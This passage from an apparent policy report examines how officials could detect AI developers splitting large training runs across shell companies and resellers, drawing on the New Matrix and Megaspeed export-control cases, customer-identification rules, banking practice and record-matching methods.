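Matching can also miss records that belong to the same person. One clerk may write a Russian name as Yekaterina and another as Ekaterina, and people may change their surnames when they marry. A date such as 4 May becomes 5 April when someone swaps the day and the month. Statistical methods can give partial credit for near matches, but a founder who wants to stay hidden can make the task harder using only genuine documents, by showing her second passport in one country and a document in her maiden name in another.

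### Two approved companies with empty offices

In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported on New Matrix, a Chinese company that the US Commerce Department had cleared to assemble Nvidia's H200 chips into AI servers. According to the report, which the Business Times carried as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the company was 17 months old and its listed address in Beijing was an unfinished space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had no record of it.

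It was the second such case. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the newspaper had reported in September that Maginfra, another approved company, had an apparently unused office. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a server maker on the US Entity List. About two dozen Chinese firms are cleared to buy or handle H200s, including well-known ones such as Baidu and BYD.

New Matrix's owners were easy to identify. Two of the main ones also appear in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to the private equity firm Wise Road and to its founder, Li Bin. The United States put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road, but nobody has shown this, and New Matrix did not respond.

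A register of beneficial owners would have given officials the two names, which they could already get from Chinese records. The link to Wise Road came from looking up what else those people were involved in. It is unclear whether Commerce did this. The Bureau of Industry and Security told the newspaper that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks and has hired more than 90 enforcement officers this year. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* quotes Liza Tobin, a former White House official for China, who doubts that either Commerce or Nvidia does enough checking. Officials may also have seen the link and decided it was too weak to justify refusing a licence.

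The connection is hard to weigh because two people who appear in the records of related companies may be fronts, former colleagues or ordinary investors. Different Chinese names can also be spelled the same way in Latin letters. The founder of the Chinese carmaker NIO, for example, is also called Li Bin, but the second character of his name is different. A pool that stored names only in Latin letters would record both men under the same name, and could attribute a carmaker's compute to a blacklisted fund. Storing names in their original script as well would prevent that particular false merge.

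An empty office would be weak evidence that a compute customer is a shell company, since a company that only rents chips needs no premises. A better warning sign would be a very large order from a company that is under two years old, has no identifiable staff and belongs to people with interests in several other buyers.

### What investigators get from incomplete registers

Defenders of registers argue that critics set too high a standard. FATF says that verification "does not imply a zero-failure approach", and recommends combining registers with information held by companies, banks and regulators, so that one source can expose an error in another. New Matrix fits this argument, because reporters who visited an address and read ordinary corporate records raised questions that a licence review apparently had not. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) also uses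 corporate records to trace Megaspeed's links to past Chinese state investment. Outsiders found the gaps in Luxembourg's register because they could read it.

The UK government reports that Companies House has removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024, helping people whose addresses strangers had used, and that its work with law enforcement has led to the seizure of millions in suspected criminal proceeds. Companies House cites an estimate that verifying every identity on the register would be worth £210 million to £400 million a year. These figures show that people use the register and that checking improves it, but they don't measure what share of hidden owners it reveals, which would be the most useful figure for a compute pool.

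Most of the successes also began with a reporter or detective who already suspected a company and used the records to learn more about it. Officials working from a pool would start with a list of customers, most of them innocent, and have to notice that two are linked. This is harder to do with the same data, but manageable if the list is short. Officials could look up the declared owners of each large customer and then those people's other companies, much as the reporters did with New Matrix.

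A false entry can also be useful. If Aster's founder pays a nominee to sign a false declaration for Lowmere, she commits an offence that prosecutors can prove without measuring any compute, and she has to trust the nominee to keep quiet. If she uses the same nominee for two companies, the nominee's name links them as well as her own would have.

The pool could learn more about owners than most registers offer by asking its large customers directly. Before a big order starts, the provider could ask for the full date of birth and passport or identity number of everyone who owns 5% or more of the company, can give it instructions or supplies its money. Lowmere has only one owner and gets all its money from Aster, so it would have to name her, lie in writing or buy its chips elsewhere.

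## Seeing the end user behind a reseller

Even with perfect ownership registers, officials could link only 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP of purchases to Aster. Aster bought the other 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP through Kestrin Hosting, the reseller. Only a sales contract connects the two companies, and companies don't normally file such contracts with a public register.

Officials therefore need to know the end user, the party that runs the workload. If they knew that Aster was using Kestrin's capacity, they could count that use toward Aster's total, bringing it to 12.0, which is over the threshold.

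### What each middleman knows

Several kinds of firm can stand between the chips and the developer, and they know different things.

| Firm | What it sells | What it usually knows about the end user | What it usually knows about the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Computing time on machines it rents or hosts | Its own client's name and payment details | How many chips the client rents, and for how long |
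| Data-centre landlord | Space, power and cooling | Nothing beyond its tenant | How much electricity the tenant draws |
| Managed-service firm | Staff and software to run a client's machines | The client and often its engineers | Often the type of job and its schedule |
| Marketplace | Introductions between chip owners and renters | A user account and a payment method | The size and length of each rental |

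One company can have several of these roles. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation, bought servers, installed them in other companies' data centres and sold the computing time. One of its landlords, DayOne, rented 18 megawatts of capacity to a Megaspeed subsidiary in Malaysia, according to ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 18 megawatts can power about 13,000 of them. At half their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about six months. A landlord can therefore tell that a tenant has enough capacity for a reportable run, but not how many clients the tenant has.

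The managed-service firm would be the best one to ask, because its staff may have set up the training job. But a developer that wants to hide something can run the job itself.

A marketplace is an awkward way to buy this much compute. Aster's 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP would take 8,000 H100s a little over three months at half their peak speed. If the marketplace rented out single servers with eight chips each, Aster would need a thousand of them, and they would probably be too scattered to train one model efficiently.

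### Counting the same compute twice

The provider in country B accurately reports that Kestrin Hosting bought 3.5, but the report doesn't mention Aster. The example has so far assumed that Kestrin bought only for Aster. Suppose it also bought 7.0 for other clients. The provider's report then shows Kestrin with 10.5, so officials investigate a company that has trained nothing, while Aster's total is still missing 3.5. The report falsely merges Kestrin's clients into one customer and falsely splits Aster's purchases.

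Kestrin could be required to report too, but the pool would then have two records of the same 3.5, one for the provider's sale to Kestrin and one for Kestrin's sale to Aster. If an analyst assigned both to Aster, its total would be 15.5 instead of 12.0. Aster is over the threshold either way, but the error would matter to an honest developer that bought 4.5 directly and 3.5 through a reseller, because it would raise the developer's total from 8.0 to 11.5. With a second reseller in the chain, the same 3.5 would appear three times and add up to 10.5 on its own.

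Officials can avoid this if each report names both the seller and the buyer. They can then subtract what each company sold from what it bought.

| Company | Bought (10^25 FLOP) | Sold on | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestrin Hosting | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Aster's parent company | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Kestrin's other clients | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |

The amounts left over add up to 10.5, which is what the provider sold. If Kestrin doesn't mention Aster, 3.5 stays under Kestrin's name, and Kestrin has to explain who used it. Kestrin could claim the capacity went unsold, but the provider can often check this because idle chips draw much less power than busy ones.

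The two reports may show different amounts. The provider might count the hours that Kestrin reserved, while Kestrin counts the hours that Aster used. They might also assume different speeds when they convert hours into FLOP. Both reports should include chip-hours and the reference number of the provider's contract, so that officials can match the reports even when the totals differ.

### How Kestrin could pass on Aster's name

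Kestrin could report its clients directly to country B's government. That would keep its client list from the provider, which may be a competitor. However, country B has to be able to enforce this reporting duty, and a reseller based outside the pool could ignore it.

Kestrin could instead give Aster's registration number to the provider, which would add it to its own report. A provider can demand this from resellers anywhere in the world, because it can refuse to switch on the machines. Kestrin might object to revealing its clients, but it could encrypt the number so that only officials could read it. The provider could not then check the number, so a false one would go unnoticed until officials looked it up.

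Resellers would probably prefer to certify that they have identified their clients and that no client has reached the warning level. This reveals the least but is nearly useless against a split run. Aster's purchase from Kestrin is 35% of the threshold, so if the warning level were 50%, Kestrin could sign the certificate truthfully. The certificate would also give officials no name or amount to add to Aster's other purchases.

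It is probably best for Kestrin to give the number to the provider and also report to the government where possible, so that officials can compare the two. If Kestrin's client is another reseller, that reseller needs the same duty, or the report will name another middleman instead of the end user.

### Two American rules for identifying customers

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Each provider would need a written programme for doing so and would have to ensure its foreign resellers had one too. A reseller is anyone who opens an account to offer the service, "in whole or in part", to a third party.

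Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider or reseller would collect the customer's name, any former business names, address and source of payment. It would also ask where the customer planned to use the service from, and record the IP addresses the customer used to manage the account. For companies, it would need the names of the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control or owns at least 25%.

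Under this proposal, if Kestrin were a foreign reseller of American cloud services and Aster were a foreign customer, Kestrin would have a file on Aster, but the file would stay with Kestrin. The stated purpose of the records is to help with law-enforcement requests, so an official would usually need a reason to ask for them. The minimum details don't include a company registration number or an LEI, so if two resellers held files on the same client, only names and contact details might connect them. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the account would be exempt once the provider had established this. An American developer could therefore split a run among several resellers without any of them having to keep a file.

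The proposal had a separate section on reporting the training of large AI models, which is closer to what a pool needs. Commerce had not finalised the proposal by March 2025. By then, one of the two orders it was meant to implement, Executive Order 14110, was no longer in force.

The rule of 15 January 2026 works through export licences instead. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau case by case, where it previously presumed refusal. The buyer must have "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list the remote end users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

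This is better for finding end users because the government gets the names before the chips leave the United States, without having to suspect anyone first, and because the rule requires the names of end users rather than of whoever signed the contract. Most customers of a data centre in China are presumably Chinese, so the list could include nearly all of them.

But the list is part of a licence application, and the data centre can take on a new customer the day after the chips arrive. The exporter also has to rely on the buyer for the names. The rule's explanation of the list does not call for company numbers, so officials could have trouble matching the list to other records.

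A compute pool could combine the two rules by requiring every reseller to identify its clients, as in the 2024 proposal, and to send the names to officials without waiting for a request, as in the 2026 rule. It would also have to add a registration number and regular updates.

### How banks deal with their customers' customers

Banks have had this problem for much longer. A small bank that can't make dollar payments directly opens an account with a larger bank that can. The larger bank, called the correspondent, then moves money for people it has never met. The smaller bank, called the respondent, is in a position much like Kestrin's.

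International anti-money-laundering standards require the correspondent to examine the respondent's reputation, supervision and controls against money laundering, but generally not to identify all of the respondent's customers. The rules are stricter when those customers can use the correspondent account directly. The correspondent must then be satisfied that the respondent has checked them and can supply information about them on request. Direct use of the account is the closest match to cloud reselling, since Aster's engineers would log in to the provider's machines.

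Banks also have a "travel rule" that requires the names of the payer and the recipient to accompany a payment from bank to bank. If Kestrin passed Aster's registration number on to the provider, the provider could identify Aster in the same way.

American law also lets the authorities demand records from a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the American bank to close the account. A pool could treat resellers in countries outside it the same way, by having providers cut off those that ignore requests for their clients' names.

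The parallel with banking has limits. Every bank payment creates a message that can include names, but a reseller can move a thousand servers from one client to another overnight without sending the provider any message. Banks also need a licence and have supervisors, while almost anyone can resell computing time.

Identifying the end user is in one respect easier for compute providers than for banks, because few clients buy 10^25 FLOP. A provider could reasonably ask for the end user's name in each of those purchases. Checking customers' customers would be very expensive for a bank that handles millions of payments, and banks have often closed respondent banks' accounts rather than pay for better checks.

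### Megaspeed from its founding to the blacklist

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International and later changed its name, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware dates the company to 2023, after the Chinese gaming and cloud firm 7Road set up a Singapore company with state backing. Both accounts could be partly right if an existing company took on a new business.

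Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and it was reportedly the largest importer of it in Southeast Asia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for C4ADS, credits these findings to Bloomberg and the *New York Times*.

A joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce began investigating possible export violations in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

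The two countries seem to have cooperated poorly after that. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that Singapore asked for American help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". Pooling customer reports would require these governments to exchange information routinely.

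In October 2025, the *New York Times* published an investigation of Megaspeed. Senator Cotton's office (2025) summarised it in a letter asking Commerce to investigate, though Commerce had already started the year before. The letter describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data centre where US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. If that is right, even an exact count of Megaspeed's chips would have overstated how much compute its clients were using.

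In *MegaSpeed*, a short review for a guide to cloud providers, Nanos, Nishball and Patel name Alibaba as Megaspeed's main customer, which the newspaper had not done. They give no evidence for this, and they could not get access to any Megaspeed cloud service to test.

Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026. In September, C4ADS described Megaspeed's ownership as a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China, which is consistent with the past state investment that Ganguly traced. Kondi lists Megaspeed as one of three routes by which restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese end users.

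In November 2026, press reports about a relationship between Megaspeed's former head and Nvidia's chief executive made the case famous. Reuters could not verify those reports, which contain little information about who used the chips.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. The department does not say in the rule that any diversion took place. The rule also lists Megaspeed's old name, "7Road International", as an alias.

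DayOne began contacting its lenders the next day. ChinaTechNews reports that DayOne is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix and told banks it would do so formally within 90 days, so the contracts may still be in force. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). DayOne also had a commercial reason to act, because investors want it to remove all links to Megaspeed before it sells shares in the United States.

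### What Megaspeed's own records show

On 1 December, Reuters described 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They show $13.3 billion in deals, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the total in Singapore dollars. Apex appears repeatedly as a customer, including in a March 2025 entry that records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems.

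According to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), the $13.3 billion includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure completed sales. About $300 million of it is cloud contracts between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. A pool that added up every contract would count that compute twice, once when one subsidiary sold it to the other and again when a client bought it.

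Two other entries probably describe the same machines. In July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 Nvidia GB300 systems from Aivres, Inspur's Californian subsidiary. The other entry, listed under Apex, is a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). Dividing 44,820 by 249 gives exactly 180 petaflops per system, which is the rated 16-bit speed of a rack of 72 GB300 chips. At half that speed, the 249 racks could do 10^26 FLOP in about 52 days, so it matters who uses them and whether officials count them twice.

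The number 2,248 also appears twice, in a purchase of H200 servers from Aivres and in a $445 million agreement with Apex. This too looks like one set of machines bought from a supplier and promised to a client.

The GB300 order came the month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. A subsidiary with another name placed the order with another seller. Reuters could not establish which orders went through, so this does not show that the list failed, but it suggests that Nvidia's partners would need to screen for Megaspeed's subsidiaries too.

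| Claim | Evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Press reports, repeated by C4ADS |
| Alibaba's subsidiary Apex ordered computing capacity from it | Internal records that Reuters reviewed, though some deals may not have gone ahead |
| Megaspeed's owners have ties to China | C4ADS says they may; Ganguly reports past state investment |
| The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex | Official, but based on a risk of diversion |
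| Megaspeed diverted chips into China | An allegation, with no public charges; the records don't show it |
| Chinese developers trained models on its chips | Plausible, but the records don't identify the end users |

Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and, according to AFP's *Megaspeed* (2026), has said it is investigating whether it complied with export controls. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies was often legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026, so a Chinese client would not by itself prove a violation.

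### Which identifier would have shown the end users

The suppliers' records could not have identified the end users. Aivres knew it was dealing with Speedmatrix, and chip serial numbers could have shown which building the servers went to, but not who logged in to them.

The landlords' records would have been slightly more useful. If DayOne and Bridge had reported their tenants' registration numbers and parent companies, officials could have added up Megaspeed's capacity across its subsidiaries, but they still would not have known who its clients were.

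C4ADS and *Time* both investigated who owned Megaspeed. Ownership matters for export licences, but a complete list of Megaspeed's owners would not have included Apex unless Alibaba also owned part of the company.

The contract between Megaspeed and Apex was the most useful place to ask. The entries for Apex apparently go back to late 2024, months before officials inspected Megaspeed. With Apex's Singapore registration number and the name of its parent, officials could have connected the purchase to Alibaba. They could have confirmed the parent easily, since Alibaba is listed and publishes consolidated accounts.

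Neither American rule compared above would have required this. The 2024 proposal covered cloud services that Americans own or that operate in the United States, while Megaspeed owned its servers and ran them in Southeast Asia. The January 2026 rule requires end-user information only when the chips are going to China or Macau. The November 2026 remote-access rule comes closer because it includes ownership checks on data centres' customers.

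Even Alibaba's name might not have identified the end user. Alibaba develops its own AI models and also sells cloud computing, so it could have used the chips itself or rented them to other developers. To find out, officials would have needed the user accounts on the machines, and ideally an identifier for each training run. They would also have had to ask Alibaba, because Megaspeed might not have known.

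A dishonest reseller could have left Apex out of its reports, so officials would want Apex to report its purchases too. Reuters found that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Each supplier's report would have shown only part of that capacity, but officials could have added it up if every supplier had recorded the same registration number for Apex.

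## Matching customer records that share no identifier

When two suppliers don't record the same number for a customer, officials have to compare whatever else the records contain, such as names, addresses and directors, to decide which records describe the same entity. Statisticians call this entity resolution. It works well when a company appears under two versions of its own name, but badly for Aster's four buyers, whose records have no name or address in common.

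### From raw records to groups

Entity resolution starts with cleaning, which puts the records into a common form. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) converted text to lower case, removed punctuation and wrote out abbreviations, such as "limited" for "ltd". Writing out abbreviations can introduce errors, because a program that expands every "St." to "street" will also change St. Mary's Lane. Removing legal forms can cause errors too. In *Combination of Rule-based and Textual Similarity Approaches to Match Financial Entities*, Samiei, Koumarelas and colleagues (2016) give the example of "united community bank" and its holding company, "united community bancorp". A program that shortened both names to "united community" would falsely merge them.

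The next step is to choose which pairs to compare. A pool of 5,000 customer records has 12,497,500 possible pairs, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of records. Matching programs for large databases therefore use blocking, which compares only records that share something, such as a postcode or a word in the name. Blocking misses any true match whose records share none of these.

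Officials could probably match a pool of 5,000 compute customers without blocking. Allen and Hatfield's ordinary text-matching programs made 400 comparisons in about seven milliseconds, so they could compare all 12.5 million pairs in under four minutes. The larger language models in the same test took almost half a second per comparison, and would need 65 days for the whole pool if they compared one pair at a time. Allen and Hatfield suggest using simple methods for the easy cases and a language model for the rest, which cut the running time by 45% in their test with no loss of accuracy. Officials would need blocking to find the customers in a company register, because comparing 5,000 customers with the UK's five million companies would mean 25 billion pairs.

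The program then scores each pair, links the pairs that score above a cut-off and groups the linked records. People check the doubtful cases. GLEIF's check for duplicate LEIs follows much the same steps.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

The most widely used scoring method comes from the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, who published it in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field:

- m is the probability that the field agrees when both records describe the same entity.
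- u is the probability that it agrees when they describe different entities.

If the field agrees, the pair gets a weight of log2(m/u). If it differs, the weight is log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The program adds the weights for all the fields, and each extra point in the total doubles the odds that the pair is a match.

Suppose 200 of the 12,497,500 pairs are true matches, meaning two records of the same company. All the figures in this example are invented.

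| Field | m | u | m/u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Address | 0.6 | 0.01 | 60 | +5.9 | −1.3 |
| Director | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 1,000 | +10.0 | −1.0 |

Before the program compares any fields, the odds that a pair is a match are 200 to 12,497,300, or about 1 to 62,500. Agreement on the name multiplies the odds by 900, and agreement on the address multiplies them by another 60. The odds are then 54,000 to 62,500, a probability of about 46%. If the two records also share a director, the odds rise a thousandfold and the probability is about 99.9%.

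Of the 233 pairs that agree on both name and address, 108 are real matches. That is the number of the 200 true matches that agree on both fields (200 × 0.9 × 0.6). The other 125 pairs are records of different customers. Only one in 100,000 such pairs agrees on both fields, but there are enough of them to produce 125.

Some programs don't account for how rare matches are. Palumbo, Rizzo and Troncy (2016), in *An Ensemble Approach to Financial Entity Matching for the FEIII 2016 Challenge*, use a related formula that assumes a pair is as likely to match as not. It would give agreement on name and address in the example a score of 99.998%. Palumbo and colleagues set their cut-off by experiment, which can make up for the error, but officials shouldn't read such a score as the probability that two customers are the same.

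Fellegi and Sunter's method has two cut-offs. The program links pairs above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided, usually for a person to check. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) says they showed that this leaves as few pairs undecided as possible for given error rates. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the choice of cut-offs as subjective. In the example, officials could simply have one person check all 233 pairs that agree on name and address, which would take about three weeks at half an hour per pair.

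Analysts also need values for m and u. They can count how often each field agrees in pairs already known to be matches or non-matches, as *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages with Markov chain based Monte Carlo* (2019) does with artificial data. Without such pairs, an algorithm can estimate which records match, calculate m and u from that estimate, and repeat until the values barely change. With either method, the estimates mostly describe companies that aren't trying to hide their identity.

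### When shell companies share an agent

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent. For example, among pairs that don't match, a shared address must not make a shared director more likely. *Fast Bayesian Record Linkage With Record-Specific Disagreement Parameters* (2020) notes that Fellegi and Sunter make this assumption for both matching and non-matching pairs.

The assumption fails for shell companies, because one formation agent may supply the address, the nominee director and even the name. Lowmere Fourteen, for example, sounds like one of a numbered series. Suppose 40 of the pool's customers are numbered Lowmere companies, each belonging to a different client. They form 780 pairs, and if a program compares names loosely, every pair will agree on all three fields. The program will assign each pair a 99.9% probability of being the same customer, which implies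 about one error among the 780 matches, but all of them will be wrong.

If the fields were independent, 54 true matches would agree on all three fields and almost no other pairs would. With the Lowmere companies in the pool, a pair that agrees on all three has only a 6% chance of being a true match (54 out of 834). Even with only ten Lowmere companies, the chance would fall to about 55%.

Officials could keep a list of formation agents' addresses and count the address, the director and the numbered name as a single clue when they all come from one agent. They could also give less weight to a director who sits on 300 boards than to one who sits on two. These steps would prevent most of the false merges, but they would leave very little in Lowmere's record to link it to anyone.

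### How one wrong link spreads

Precision is the share of a program's links that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that it finds. The F1 score combines them as twice their product divided by their sum. In the example, before adding the Lowmere series, three possible rules give these results:

| Rule for linking two records | Correct links | Wrong links | Precision | Recall | F1 |
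|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name agrees | 180 | 12,497 | 1.4% | 90% | 3% |
| Name and address agree | 108 | 125 | 46% | 54% | 50% |
| Name, address and director agree | 54 | About 0 | 99.9% | 27% | 43% |

The strictest rule suits a program that merges records without human review. The middle rule suits a program that lists possible matches for officials to check, because they can reject wrong matches but can't see any that the list leaves out.

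A matching program can score well on individual pairs of records and still produce badly wrong groups. If it links A to B and B to C, it also treats A and C as the same customer, even if it never compared them. If it correctly finds a group of 20 records and another of 30, then makes one wrong link between them, the merged group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs, of which 600 are wrong. *TransClean* (2025) uses these implied matches to look for errors, because a false link tends to imply other matches that make no sense.

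A program can prevent some of this by allowing each record only one match. That works when each of two lists includes every company once. It would be a mistake for compute customers, because a developer can have accounts with five providers.

### Names with several spellings

Arabic and Cyrillic names lead to false splits because they often have several Latin spellings, such as Muhammad, Mohammed and Mohamed, or Yuri, Yury and Iurii. Chinese names can cause both kinds of error. The surname Zhang may be spelled Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong, while different characters can have the same Latin spelling, as with the two men called Li Bin. Company names are harder still, because a Chinese company's English name may not be a transliteration. For example, Inspur's Chinese name is Langchao, and comparing letters would not connect the two.

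In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) measured how hard people's names are to match. Huyut invented bank customers from 7,103 entries on the British and EU sanctions lists, writing some names as a Turkish bank might. An ordinary text-matching program found every customer whose name was exactly as listed and 90.5% of those with Turkish spellings of Cyrillic names, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

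Huyut then added embeddings, which GLEIF also uses to find near matches, and included names in their original script. This raised the figures to 96% and 74%. The Cyrillic names gained more, probably because the lists often give them in Cyrillic too. This is another reason for a pool to store names in their original script. The pool should also collect Chinese customers' registered Chinese names.

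Language models also have trouble with scripts. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 601 pairs of names, each pair belonging to one person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. Asked in Marathi, the model recognised 35.1% of the pairs in Latin letters but only 8.5% in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Moving the cut-off for declaring a match raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching Devanagari pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%, so the model did have much of the information it needed. A pool that uses such a model should test it and set a cut-off for each script separately.

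### Tests on registers and sanctions lists

The test most similar to pooling compute customer records was a 2016 contest to link company records, held by the Office of Financial Research (OFR), part of the US Treasury, and a US standards agency. Experts matched a sample by hand, and eight teams then tried to match banks in a regulators' register to LEI records and to companies that file with the SEC (OFR, 2016).

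The best F1 scores were 97.4% for the LEI records and 88.4% for the SEC records, but the averages were only about 80% and 62%. Palumbo and colleagues missed true matches mainly because they required postcodes to agree exactly. Samiei and colleagues also tried looking companies up on financial websites, but found the right company less than 2% of the time, partly because small local banks often had no profile. A new shell company would be even less likely to have one.

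Sanctions data are messier. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) presents 755,540 labelled pairs from 293 sources. A rule-based program scored an F1 of 91.3%, and the language model GPT-4o scored 99.0%. These scores overstate the accuracy of both, because 77% of the pairs are matches and a program that accepted every pair would score 87%. Error rates on the non-matching pairs are more useful. The rule-based program wrongly accepted about 62% of them and GPT-4o about 4%, a much larger gap than the one between their F1 scores.

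Allen and Hatfield compared sanctioned organisations' names and addresses with altered versions, such as "Havin Bank Limited" and "Haven Banking Co." Compared with the best text-matching program, language models made 92% fewer wrong matches and found 11% more true ones. But another language model wrote the close variations, half of the 2,756 test pairs were matches, and all the data came from ten countries that use the Latin alphabet.

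Spain's central bank has a task closer to pooling, since it must match foreign companies reported by Spanish lenders to official records. *Beyond Traditional Algorithms* (Azqueta-Gavaldon and Ramos Cosgrove, 2025) tested methods for this on 65 Portuguese cases. Chat models such as Microsoft Copilot had F1 scores above 96% but wrongly accepted 40–80% of the non-matches. One smaller model accepted every case and still scored 95.9%, which implies that only about five cases were non-matches, too few to show which method is safest. The proposed system sensibly has a "doubtful" category for people to review.

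OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a more elaborate review for its own database. One language model proposes a decision on each pair of records, and a second looks for reasons to distrust it. If the two disagree, a person decides. In one case, ordinary matching scored two Austrian records of deputy councillors at 0.97 out of 1, but one was for the village of Schlins and the other for Schruns. A language model detected the difference. The models also make strange mistakes, such as treating it as implausible that a defence minister could later become prime minister.

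Rules can still be safer than language models for comparing simple facts. Huyut had three language models review possible sanctions matches, and they wrongly cleared 1.5–2.2% of the listed people. A plain rule for comparing birth dates missed nobody once Huyut excluded 21 faulty test records, which had made the rule look only about as safe as the models.

### Links that names don't show

Most of these tests involve deciding whether two records describe the same company or person, but officials looking for Aster have to connect different companies. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) tested this with US federal contractors, which must name their ultimate parent when they register. The programs received only the names of a possible subsidiary and parent.

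| Names of subsidiary and parent | Share of true links | Found by the best text-matching program | Found using embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical after cleaning | 55.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share a distinctive word | 21.5% | 49.9% | 64.3% |
| Share no distinctive word | 23.5% | 4.2% | 4.7% |

All six pairs of Aster's buyers belong in the last row. Errors in the contractor data don't explain the poor result. Gupta checked a sample of these links against the subsidiary lists that parent companies file with the SEC and confirmed 64.2% of them, compared with 0.16% when the lists came from randomly chosen parents.

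Blocking made the problem worse, since seven methods combined selected for comparison only 6.8% of the links in the last row. Comparing every pair did not solve the problem either. In a separate test of whole families, it raised the F1 score for pairs from 32.2% to 39.4%, but the share of families that were exactly right fell from 16.6% to 14.9%. That drop could be chance because the test had only 181 families, though false links did merge separate families.

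Addresses and phone numbers helped little, mainly because most parents had no contracts of their own and so no contact details in the data. A compute pool would have fewer gaps, because it compares customers with one another and every customer gives its provider some contact details. But among the true links for which Gupta had both addresses, at most 10% had matching addresses.

Gupta seems right to conclude that programs need evidence from outside the records, such as ownership filings. Language models like those in GLEIF's pilot could process the filings of HEICO, an American aerospace company, and identify Blue Aerospace as a company it owns. They would not find Lowmere in Aster's filings, because the founder owns Lowmere privately.

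Customers who hide also differ from the companies in these tests because they can choose a new name, address and director for each purchase, which lowers m for every field they expect officials to compare. Smith and colleagues leave deliberate evasion out of their benchmark. True matches are also much rarer in a pool than in these tests. If a model wrongly accepted 4% of the 12,497 non-matching pairs with similar names in the example, it would make about 500 false links and at most 180 correct ones.

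Nobody has a list of hidden compute customers to measure recall against. Officials could create a small one by having a few test companies rent chips through agents and resellers, without telling the analysts. This would at least show whether the matching finds customers who make a modest effort to hide.

### Payments, contacts and network addresses

Providers have other information that could link customers with different names.

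| Field | What a match may show | Why unrelated customers might match | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment source | One party pays for both | Law firms and payment companies act for many clients | Open a bank account for each buyer |
| Email addresses and phone numbers | One person manages both accounts | Consultants work for several customers | Use new contact details for each account |
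| Network addresses used to log in | The same staff or office runs both | Shared offices and privacy services | Use a different privacy service for each account |
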